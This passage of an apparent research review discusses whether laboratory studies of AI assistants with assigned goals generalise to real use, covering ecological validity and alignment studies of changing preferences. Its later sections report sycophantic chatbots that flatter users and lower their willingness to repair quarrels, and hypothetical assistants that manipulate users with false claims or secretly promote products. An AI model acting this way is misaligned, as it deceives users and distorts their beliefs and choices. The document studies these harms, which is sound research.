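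METR's first trial would have had this problem severely if the researchers had handed each bug to a freelancer who had never seen the project. The freelancer would have lacked both five years of knowledge and a personal interest in the outcome. AI might well have helped the freelancer more, and it would have looked as though AI is better at helping with other people's goals.

Better matching would help. A bug could go to another regular contributor to the same project, and the jacket to another motorcyclist. The owner could also write a page of background or answer the recipient's questions. If this cut the difference from 10 points to 4, missing information would most likely explain the other 6. But the page might also persuade the recipient that the goal is worth pursuing, as Latham's explanations did for assigned targets, so researchers would have to measure commitment as well as knowledge.

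Most researchers want to know how much an assistant helps, so they also need people who work without one. Suppose that with the assistant, 70% of people succeed with their own goals and 60% with other people's, as before, and that without it, 55% and 50% do. The assistant then adds 15 points for people's own goals and 10 for other people's, so a study of assigned goals would understate its benefit by a third. To have the same 80% chance of detecting this 5-point difference, a study would need nearly 3,000 people in each of the four groups. It could use fewer people if each pursued several goals, but the sessions would be longer, and people who dislike working without AI would have more reason to leave.

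## Must a laboratory study resemble real use to be informative?

An experiment that isolated the effect of goal ownership could need thousands of participants, so most evidence about AI assistants will probably keep coming from studies that assign people goals. Critics often complain that such evidence lacks ecological validity, usually meaning that the study was unrealistic, though the term originally had a more precise meaning.

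### From cues to realism

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. As Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches someone's senses and the thing in the world that it indicates. For example, the size of a car's image on the eye is a cue to its distance, but an imperfect one, because a toy car close by can cast an image of the same size. Brunswik used the term to describe cues, so in his sense it doesn't apply to experiments.

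AI assistants depend on cues too. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people searching the web want a picture. In a laboratory, where their instructions say "find a picture", 16 of the 20 type the word "picture" and none of the other 80 do. At home, only 2 of the 20 type it, and again none of the other 80 do. The correlation between typing the word and wanting a picture is 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.29 at home. Among people who don't type it, 5% want a picture in the laboratory and 18% at home, so the word's absence is much weaker evidence at home. These figures are invented, but none of the 33 picture searches that Verberne and colleagues collected contained such a word. An experimenter can therefore change a cue's ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, just by writing the instructions, however realistic the rest of the study is.

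Brunswik had a separate idea about how to make results generalise, which he called *representative design*. He wanted researchers to choose stimuli, tasks and situations with the care they usually take in choosing participants, by first specifying the conditions they wanted to draw conclusions about and then sampling from those.

A large sample of people doesn't make up for a small sample of situations. Suppose an assistant's benefit varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. However many people take part, a study with *k* randomly chosen tasks can't estimate the average benefit across all tasks with a standard error below 10/√*k*. This minimum is 10 points with one task and about 3 with ten. Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants but only ten medical cases.

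A study can have a representative design even when the experimenter assigns the goals. A researcher could collect a thousand requests that office workers have made to a chatbot, draw fifty at random and assign them to participants. These tasks would represent office use better than tasks that a few volunteers brought from their own work.

Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015), in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, show how much a study can miss by sampling too narrowly. They wrote short stories for 180 search topics, such as one about someone back from a holiday in Thailand who wants to know the country's former name. They then asked online workers what they would type first, which gave about 44 queries per topic. When the researchers scored the search results, query wording accounted for 53 to 59% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 19 to 28% for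 the search system and 11 to 18% for the topic. Tests of search engines usually use one wording per topic, so they leave out the largest of these sources of variation.

The figures for wording are somewhat inflated. There were thousands of wordings and only about 150 systems, and a factor with more values can account for more variation by chance. Unusual wordings also tended to retrieve pages that nobody had judged, which the scoring treated as irrelevant. But wording's share of the variation would have to fall by more than half to equal the share for choice of system.

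### What the label leaves out

Later psychologists merged Brunswik's two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean realism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines it as how far a research context indicates, or generalises to, real-world environments. That definition covers both how closely a study resembles ordinary life and whether its results hold there, so someone who objects that a study is unrealistic can seem to have shown that its results don't generalise.

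Holleman and colleagues object that researchers seldom define "ecological validity" or explain how they judged a study against it. They compare this with an 1899 dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which he shut hungry cats in boxes and timed how long they took to find the latch. Wesley Mills argued that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike complained that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

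Mills may well have been right about the cats. A frightened cat might scratch at the walls and find the latch by accident, whereas a calm one would have looked around first. That objection would have been useful because it links something about the box to a specific change in the result. Thorndike could have tested it by letting the cats get used to the box.

Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers stop appealing to the "real world" in general and specify the context they are interested in. A laboratory is a good place to study how children behave in a strange room, for example, but a poor place to study how they behave at home. Similarly, a study with assigned questions may represent a student doing set homework quite well but be a poor guide to how someone worried about her tax return would behave.

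### Experiments that aren't meant to generalise

Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that psychologists often don't intend to predict what happens outside the laboratory, so their results shouldn't be criticized for failing to do it. An experimenter may be testing a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory. She may want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Or she may show that an effect is strong by producing it in conditions that ought to prevent it.

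A laboratory study doesn't have to resemble real use to disprove a universal claim or show that something is possible. *ChatBench* refutes the claim that people with a chatbot will always do about as well as the chatbot alone. Its participants were answering exam questions for ten cents each, but a claim about everybody includes them. The AssistanceZero study shows that an assistant can infer a stranger's detailed plan from what the stranger builds. One success is enough to establish this, even if few people ever have such a plan.

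The medical role-players may be an example of an effect that appears even when conditions make it less likely. They had the patient's symptoms in writing and still left some out, so it would be surprising if patients without a written summary never did. This argument isn't conclusive, because a real patient feels pain, which can remind her to mention it.

An artificial setting can also make a test possible. To find out whether an assistant copes with a change of goal, a researcher has to know when the goal changed, and can arrange this by playing a sound that tells all participants to switch.

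Mook's defence doesn't cover estimates of how often something happens. An assistant that can infer a plan may do so for one user in two or one in a thousand, and someone deciding whether to buy it needs to know which. Lin, Werner and Inzlicht (2021), in *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, accept that a test of a theory doesn't have to be externally valid, but argue that external validity matters when researchers document phenomena, develop theories or advise policymakers. They also warn that theories and experiments can become so closely matched that the theories explain only what happens in laboratories. Similarly, an assistant could end up working only in laboratories if both the people it learns from and the people who test it have blueprints, as in the AssistanceZero study.

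### What the situation means to the participant

In laboratory studies of aggression, a participant may press a button to give a stranger an electric shock or a blast of noise. This looks nothing like a fight outside a bar. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep*, argue that whether such a result generalises depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation and their actions than on surface realism. If a participant believes the button hurts somebody, pressing it may be evidence about aggression elsewhere.

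Whether an assigned goal preserves what an action means in real use depends on what the researcher measures. In the password study, everyone had an assigned goal and saw the same pages, so both conditions looked equally realistic. But only people using their own accounts could be risking something when they entered a password.

An assigned goal can also change what a small action means. Breaking a block is a correction for someone with a blueprint but may be an experiment for someone designing her own house, even though the game and the movements are the same.

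The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity as the extent to which participants experience a study's environment as the investigator supposes they do. Researchers can partly check this by asking participants. For example, a researcher who wants to study careful decisions could ask people afterwards what they thought would happen if they got the answer wrong. If most say "nothing", she has studied something other than careful decisions.

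### Laboratory and field results side by side

Whether laboratory results hold elsewhere can partly be tested. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) found 38 effects for which earlier reviews had averaged laboratory and field studies separately. The two sets of averages correlated at .73, which they took as a sign that the laboratory had been discovering truth rather than trivialities.

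Mitchell (2012) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* with 217 comparisons from 82 reviews. After he removed one outlier, the overall correlation was almost the same as in the earlier analysis, but correlations differed widely between branches of psychology.

| Branch | Comparisons | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
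| Industrial and organisational | 72 | .89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality | 22 | .83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social | 80 | .53 | 21 of 80 |
| All branches | 216 | .71 | 30 of 215 |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation fell to .55. Nearly 23% of small effects reversed direction in the field, compared with 6% of medium effects and under 3% of large ones. Social psychologists study more small effects, which partly explains the lower correlation in their discipline.

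A high correlation between laboratory and field effects doesn't mean that the effects are the same size. If every effect were half as large in the field, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's collection, the average effect was .17 in both settings, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of .18. An average laboratory effect could therefore easily be zero in the field, or twice as large.

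How closely laboratory and field results agree also varies by topic. In Anderson and colleagues' collection, the sight of a weapon increased aggression by about 0.21 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.17 in the field, which is consistent with Berkowitz and Donnerstein's argument. Violent media had an effect of 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.42 in the field. The difference between men and women in helping others went in opposite directions in the two settings.

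The collection also includes goal-setting. People with harder targets outperformed people with easier ones by 0.62 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. Having a say in the target made little difference in either setting. This is reassuring about Latham's and Locke's findings, but employers usually assign workers' goals in field studies too. That may be one reason why results about work carry over so well from the laboratory to the field. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if people pursued their own goals.

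These collections probably overstate how well a typical laboratory study generalises. A topic gets a review only after many researchers have studied it, usually with some success, and averaging removes the peculiarities of single experiments. Coppock and Green (2014) also found a strong correspondence when they reanalysed social science experiments run in both settings, but they warn that the ad hoc choice of comparisons may distort it. Mitchell told the Association for Psychological Science that external validity is something "you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting".

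### Direction and size

Economists have had a similar argument about games in which people divide money. In the *dictator game*, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. More than 60% of people give something. The average gift is about a fifth of the money, although few people give a fifth of their cash to strangers on the street.

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, attribute such differences to five things that can vary between the laboratory and elsewhere: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who takes part and how much is at stake. They express a person's satisfaction with an action *a* as

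*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the effect on her wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes, *v*, affect both. Social norms, *n*, and scrutiny, *s*, affect only *M*. If keeping all the money feels selfish, being watched makes it feel worse, so people should give more in a laboratory than in private. If she is choosing between two investment funds and neither choice feels wrong, *M* drops out and scrutiny shouldn't matter.

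The model is useful because it predicts when a laboratory result will be biased and in which direction. It would apply to an assistant study if, for example, participants felt that copying a chatbot's answer without reading it was cheating. They would then check the answers more when someone was watching.

In a 2010 reply to Levitt and List, Colin Camerer distinguished two views of experiments, as Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) describe in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. On the policy view, experiments should predict what will happen in a particular setting, while on the science view they reveal general principles. He considered it irrelevant to the science view whether a result carries over to a particular field setting. He also argued that experimenters can change most features of a laboratory study to make it resemble another setting, and that there was no evidence that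 results from studies designed this way fail to carry over.

Kessler and Vesterlund reject part of this argument, because a general principle has to hold somewhere outside the experiment. But they think both sides were arguing about the wrong thing, since most laboratory studies are meant to show the direction of an effect and few its size. Levitt and List themselves accept that the direction is likely to generalise.

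The size of an effect carries over to other settings only under stricter conditions than its direction does. Suppose an outcome is *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*\*), where *X*₁ is what the experimenter varies and *X*\* is everything else that matters, such as stakes and experience. The size carries over if *Y* changes linearly with *X*₁ and *X*\* doesn't alter the slope. The direction carries over as long as a change in *X*\* doesn't reverse the effect. When *X*₁ is whether someone has an assistant, linearity isn't an issue, so the size carries over if the assistant helps equally in every setting.

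If an assistant helps more with people's own goals than with assigned ones, a laboratory study with assigned goals will get the direction of the effect right but its size wrong. Even the direction isn't guaranteed to carry over to real use, though. In experiments, AI tools made programmers faster at writing a simple web server in 2022 but slower on their own projects in 2025. The experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the reversal to the assigned task, but anyone who had used the first result to predict the direction of the second would have been wrong.

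Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, conclude that nobody can say much about generalizability with confidence until more field experiments connect laboratories to the settings of interest. Research on AI assistants has even fewer such experiments, so a researcher who reports only the direction of an effect, not its size, should still explain why the effect wouldn't reverse in real use.

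### Nurses in a ward and in a copy of one

Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, have argued about whether studies outside the laboratory are worth doing. In 2004, Jesper Kjeldskov, Mikael Skov and their colleagues tested a handheld patient record with six nurses working on a real hospital ward and six in a laboratory copy of a ward, with beds, a corridor and actors as patients.

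The researchers asked whether testing in the field was "worth the hassle". The laboratory test revealed 36 usability problems and took 34 hours of their time, while the field test revealed 23 and took 65 hours. Fourteen problems appeared only in the laboratory and one only in the field.

The result annoyed many of their colleagues. Ten years later, *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014) reviewed the replies. It found 16 publications that compared laboratory and field tests, none of which had repeated the original experiment. Several found that a good laboratory test catches most of the problems that a field test does. Others found extra problems in the field, and one found that people rated the system more highly there. The comparisons are hard to combine because the field tests took place in settings as different as a train, a city centre at rush hour and the area just outside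 a research centre.

Kjeldskov and Skov concluded that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, rather than whether to. A laboratory gives researchers more control, and a field study usually gives them more realism. They can make a laboratory more realistic by building a copy of a hospital ward, or gain control in the field by running an experiment on a real ward, but each approach has a drawback. For example, a nurse who must try every function for the researchers is no longer working an ordinary shift.

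The original count of problems favoured the laboratory partly because researchers could make sure that nurses used the parts of the system they wanted to test, whereas nurses on the ward used what their patients required. If nobody opens a confusing screen during a normal shift, researchers will find it in the laboratory but not in the field, and it may hardly matter. Counting problems also doesn't show whether the device fits into people's lives, which is why Kjeldskov and Skov now recommend longer field studies with less control.

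### A three-step test

An objection to an assigned goal should be specific enough to be wrong. A critic, or the researcher herself, can get there in three steps:

1. Name the claim that the study is supposed to support, including whether it concerns a possibility, a direction, a size or a ranking.
2. Name the feature that assigning the goal changed, such as the stakes, the wording or how complete the goal is.
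3. Give a reason to expect that feature to alter the effect, and say which way.

Suppose participants in a lab study can't find the button that stops an AI agent. They have less at stake than real users because the experimenters assigned their goals. Real users might search longer, so fewer of them would fail. But the button would still be hard to find, so the designers should move it without waiting for a field study.

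Assigning the goal matters more if the claim is that 40% of people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Someone doing her own tax return has more reason to check the answers than a participant does, so 40% is probably too high for people like her, provided they can recognise a mistake.

Suppose one shopping assistant finds a suitable jacket faster than another in a study where experimenters assign the goal in precise words, such as "brown leather, size medium". If the faster assistant matches keywords and the slower one asks questions, the precise words favour the faster one, and the ranking could reverse for someone who has only a rough idea of what they want. If both assistants work in the same way, there is no obvious reason for the ranking to reverse.

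When the reason is plausible but uncertain, the researcher can vary the feature while still assigning goals. She could give half of the participants the precise description and the other half only "find a jacket you would wear to work". If the faster assistant keeps its lead in both groups, the lead doesn't depend on the precise wording, although it might still depend on the stakes.

A result can also fail for a reason nobody thought of. More than a fifth of the small laboratory effects in Mitchell's collection reversed in the field, and presumably few of the original researchers expected it. A small advantage for one assistant therefore needs a second test with different tasks, even when no one can find a flaw in the first.

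## Which claims about alignment can these studies support?

Studies of AI assistants can show whether a finished job meets a specification much better than they can show whether people were still glad to have the result a year later. The table ranks six claims about whether an assistant does what people want, from most to least supported.

| Claim | Evidence from assigned goals | Evidence from people's own goals |
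|---|---|---|
| The assistant completes a target the person has stated | Strong | Fair, though success is harder to score |
| It infers a target from a known set | Good | Weak, because nobody knows the full set |
| It asks when it is unsure | Fair | Fair |
| It helps people work out what they want | None | Some, mostly that goals become clearer |
| It leaves their aims uncorrupted | One narrow test | Flattering chatbots change what people intend |
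| They endorse the result later | None | Almost none |

Studies that assign goals can support the claim that an assistant can achieve a stated goal. The trial in which freelancers wrote a web server with Copilot is good evidence for this, even though the freelancers didn't want a web server for themselves. But participants may not give the assistant the whole goal. In Chang and colleagues' study, they often left out part of a question when they typed it, even though it was on the screen in front of them. An assistant can therefore do exactly what someone typed and still miss that person's goal.

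The AssistanceZero study shows that an assistant can infer a target, but only for houses like those in its training. People's own goals may not resemble anything in that training.

Asking questions helped both with simulated users and with Fitbit users who had symptoms of their own, and together these results make the claim that asking helps more believable than either would alone. In both cases, though, the questions already had answers, as when a patient is asked whether her neck is stiff. The finding may not apply to questions that a user has to think through first, such as whether she would rather earn more or work less, which she may need a month to decide.

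The other three claims are about what happens to the aim itself, and an experimenter who fixes the aim has little left to observe.

### Why a fixed goal can't register a change of mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics to people whose wishes change. At step *t*, θₜ covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including her beliefs and moods. The assistant's actions can affect θₜ₊₁, so they can change what she wants. Somebody then has to decide which θ to use for scoring. There are at least three options, where *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the things that happen and θₙ is what she wants at the end.

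| Whose wishes count | Score |
|---|---|
| Those she started with | *R*(*x*₀, θ₀) + *R*(*x*₁, θ₀) + *R*(*x*₂, θ₀) + … |
| Those she has at each moment | *R*(*x*₀, θ₀) + *R*(*x*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*x*₂, θ₂) + … |
| Those she ends with | *R*(*x*₀, θₙ) + *R*(*x*₁, θₙ) + *R*(*x*₂, θₙ) + … |

A study with an assigned goal uses the first of the three scores, *R*(outcome, θ₀). The experimenter also tells participants to keep the same goal throughout. If they do, every θₜ equals θ₀ and all three scores are equal. An assistant that serves people's original wishes can therefore get the same results as one that would change those wishes to make them easier to satisfy, and adding participants won't distinguish the two.

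Outside the lab, the scores can differ. Suppose the woman looking for a brown leather jacket sees a suede one and changes her mind. The following ratings out of ten are invented.

| | By her original wish | By her later wish |
|---|---|---|
| Brown leather | 8 | 5 |
| Suede | 4 | 9 |

An assistant that leads her to the suede jacket leaves her four points worse off by her original wish and four points better off by her later one. An experimenter who had assigned "brown leather" would see only the score for the original wish, and would count choosing suede as a mistake. More likely, a participant who came to prefer the suede would report the brown one anyway, because that was the task, and the experimenter would not record the change of mind.

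Recording the second column as well wouldn't show whether the assistant did a good job. Perhaps she learned that suede is lighter and that her city gets very little rain. Or perhaps the shop pays a commission on suede, and the assistant manipulated her by falsely saying that brown leather cracks in the cold. The four numbers could be the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points by his current wishes but turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100 points to him. If an assistant adds up his satisfaction at each moment, the total becomes positive with the third theory. Most people would call this manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure. They call a situation *normatively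 ambiguous* when no way of acting is best by every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. We may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which θ should count, so somebody has to make a moral judgement.

Holding an assistant to a person's original wish can also go wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored on his original ambition would do best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he became. The paper compares eight rules for choosing which θ to use, and each one either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the assistant extremely cautious. One rule, for example, allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant, which in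 Bob's case means the assistant can only do nothing.

If developers also use scores on assigned goals to choose between assistants, they will favour one that steers the woman back to brown leather after she has found something she likes better.

### What a fixed goal can still catch

A fixed goal allows a clean test of whether an assistant diverts people from an aim they know. Suppose a researcher asks 200 people to book the cheapest quiet hotel room within walking distance of a station, giving half of them an ordinary assistant and half an assistant with secret instructions to promote a particular chain. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second book a room that doesn't fit the description, the promotion diverted about 20 in every 100 people in the second group. If they had been planning their own holidays, some of the 30% might have decided they liked the chain's swimming pool, and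 the researcher would have had to work out which of them the assistant had helped.

The 20% might not hold for real travellers. Low stakes could make participants quicker to accept the assistant's proposals, but participants also have a written description to check the room against. The test also doesn't measure whether the assistant changes what people want. The assistant might persuade a participant that quiet hotels are dull, but she would still book a quiet one because the instructions required it.

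Another defence of assigned goals is that much paid work consists of carrying them out. A clerk sent to buy a watch for his boss shouldn't come back with a bracelet, even if he has learned a lot about jewellery in the shop. When a bookkeeper or translator uses an assistant, *R*(outcome, θ₀) is close to what the employer cares about, and a worker's change of mind may really be an error. Employers can change their minds too, but a study with assigned goals is still better evidence about assistants that help people carry out instructions at work than about assistants that help them decide how to live.

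### Chatbots that help people set goals

To test whether an assistant helps people work out what they want, researchers have to let participants set their own goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people set personal goals, such as running a marathon or learning Python, with one of five chatbots. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions. The others guided people step by step, and some also suggested examples or pointed out what was missing from a goal.

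Guidance and feedback led to more specific goals and better plans for acting on them, while suggestions made no difference to the main outcomes. But people were no more committed to the improved goals and no more determined to act on them. A chatbot that turns "learn Python" into "finish a Python course by June" has helped someone who wants to learn Python, but the study can't show whether a different goal would have made that person happier.

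An older program tried to tell people which of their goals to pursue. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked people to list at least five goals, estimate the hours each would take and rate its value as a percentage of their most important life goal. The program then recommended the goal with the most value per hour. A goal worth 100% that takes 2,000 hours earns 0.05% an hour, while one worth 2% that takes four hours earns 0.5%, so a method like this can easily recommend the smaller goal.

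People rated the recommended goals as less useful and less interesting than goals the program picked at random from their lists. Lieder and colleagues think the program mostly recommended goals that people could finish quickly. If the experimenters had assigned the goals and set each goal's value and hours, the recommendations would have been right by definition and nobody would have noticed the problem.

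The experiment couldn't establish which goals were best. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions may be biased against goals that are good for them, although a fondness for their own choices wouldn't explain why they preferred the random goals to the program's. People who chose a goal without the program were also more motivated and planned to spend a median of eight hours on it in the coming week, compared with two hours for the program's recommendation. The difference in hours is hard to interpret because they were choosing a goal for that week, while people using the program were setting goals for the month.

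Ratings given on the day of a study may not predict what people do later. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and had each person set three career goals. One group just typed in their goals. Another first answered a written questionnaire about their work and priorities, and the third talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach based on Anthropic's Claude. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress.

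| | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Specificity of goals (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals that weren't about careers | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |

People who talked to Leon reported significantly more progress than those with no support, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire. The comparison with the questionnaire is shaky because more people dropped out of that group. The app made them stay for at least 20 minutes, and 53 quit during the first session, compared with 31 in the other two groups together. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is. After further losses, the analysis covered 323 people.

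Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals. It did not make the goals more self-concordant, meaning closer to people's interests and values. People may therefore have worked harder because they felt someone would check. They may also have exaggerated their progress, since they reported it in the same app that had made them feel accountable. The researchers had no other record of it.

The most interesting result for alignment is that two in five goals set with the coach, Leon, weren't about careers, although the instructions asked for career goals. The researchers had told Leon to follow people's lead if they cared more about something else. Scoring the goals against the assigned topic would have counted all of these as failures. Schimpf and colleagues think Leon may have uncovered what really mattered to people.

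That is plausible. People who set at least one non-career goal with Leon rated their goals as more self-concordant than those who set only career goals. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the kind of goal, and people may find personal goals more appealing than professional ones. Nobody asked participants before they met Leon what they wanted most, so the trial can't show whether Leon uncovered an existing wish or talked them into a new one. Because the researchers let people choose their goals instead of assigning them, they had no known θ₀.

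In *Optimized but Unowned*, an AI wrote goals for some participants, while others wrote their own. The AI's goals scored higher for qualities such as being specific and measurable, averaging 4.69 out of 5 compared with 3.70. Text quality alone would therefore have suggested that the AI's goals were better. But participants with AI-written goals agreed less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (an average of 4.92 out of 7, compared with 6.30). Two weeks later, 332 of the 470 participants returned. Among them, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 47% of those whose goals came from the AI.

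The researchers attribute this mainly to who wrote the goals. But the two groups' goals also differed in content. The AI had only a short reflection on the past year to work from, and the instructions for writing that reflection deliberately avoided mentioning goals, so the AI may often have guessed wrong. People could feel that a goal wasn't theirs because an AI wrote it or because they didn't want to pursue it. In the researchers' statistical analysis, how far people felt the goals were theirs accounted for about a third of the difference in action, but a badly chosen goal would lower that feeling too. Having the AI rewrite goals that people had already drafted would separate the two explanations.

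Participants also couldn't change the goals the AI wrote for them, while someone using a chatbot at home can edit a goal or ask for another. The result is a good reason not to let an assistant write people's goals outright, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant that helps people revise their own.

### Flattering chatbots and real quarrels

An assistant can also change what people want when they only asked for advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using chatbots that flatter their users, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, they then randomly assigned participants to receive flattering or critical replies about a conflict with another person.

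In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from an online forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read one reply, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism, on a seven-point scale.

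| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were in the same direction every time, but they were one and a half to three times as large when the quarrel was imaginary. A researcher who had tested only imaginary quarrels would have correctly concluded that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, but would probably have overestimated the effect.

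People may be harder to sway about their own lives, but these experiments can't establish that because they also differed in other ways. Participants discussed real quarrels in a live conversation but read a single written reply about imagined ones, and the real quarrels were all different. Someone imagining a quarrel also knows only what the researchers have written, so the chatbot's verdict is a large part of the evidence, whereas someone recalling a real one knows what the other person said and how they said it. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the live conversations as less controlled but more ecologically valid.

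No study that assigned participants the goal could have found this effect, because telling them to reconcile with the sister would have made willingness to reconcile part of the task. Because the study assigned chatbots at random, it also shows that the chatbots caused the difference, which records of ordinary use cannot show.

The forum had judged who was in the wrong in the imaginary cases, but the researchers had only one person's account of each real quarrel, so they didn't know who was at fault. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and for them the flattering chatbot was right. This is unlikely to be true of most participants, because their conflicts resembled the forum's, but being less willing to apologise doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong.

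The study also had no comparison group that used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a change from how a person's wishes would have developed without the assistant. By that standard, Cheng and colleagues measured the difference between two kinds of influence. That difference may have arisen because flattery hardened people's attitudes, because criticism softened them, or both. A neutral chatbot was difficult to make because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

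### Regret in real conversations

Some harms are too rare to turn up in an experiment, or too serious for researchers to cause on purpose. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, had AI models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

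Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they looked for cases where chatbots confirmed delusions, passed judgement on a user's partner or scripted a user's messages to an ex.

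Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Studies that assign programming problems therefore test assistants where this sort of influence is least likely.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, people appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". At that rate, a laboratory study of a thousand conversations would have about a five in six chance of finding no cases. Participants with an assigned goal would also have trouble producing a case, because they can't feel misrepresented by a message to an imaginary ex-husband.

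Regret is useful evidence about what people want, but it depends on how things turn out. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that the chatbot wrote may decide that it expressed his feelings perfectly if she replies warmly, but that it never sounded like him if she blocks him. Some people who feel regret also never return to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

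The main limitation is that the transcripts don't show what users were like before they talked to the chatbot. A user who thinks her neighbours are spying on her may have got the idea from the chatbot, or may have come to it because it agreed with her. The data can't show which, and there is no randomly chosen group to compare her with. The AI's ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this figure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

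### Asking people afterwards

Researchers who can't tell whether a change of mind was learning or manipulation could ask the person whether she is happy with it, but they usually ask too soon. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

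Approval was below average when people had apparently acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. We would expect this if people judge a conversation by what they believe afterwards. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone convinced of a conspiracy is grateful to the chatbot for revealing it. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the person convinced of the conspiracy is scoring the conversation by θₙ, which the assistant helped to produce.

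Waiting two weeks helps with some of this, because people have had time to act on a goal or drop it, and politeness towards the researchers matters less. But waiting doesn't show what people wanted before they used the assistant, so researchers need to ask about that at the start and put the same questions to people who had no assistant. They could also tell people how the assistant had influenced them. If the woman with the suede jacket learns about the commission and the false claim about leather, and still prefers suede, her endorsement is much stronger evidence than her approval in the shop.

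None of these studies of goals, quarrels or conversations did that, and none followed people for longer than about two weeks. In that time, researchers could find out whether someone had started a Python course, but not whether Derek was right to become a poet.
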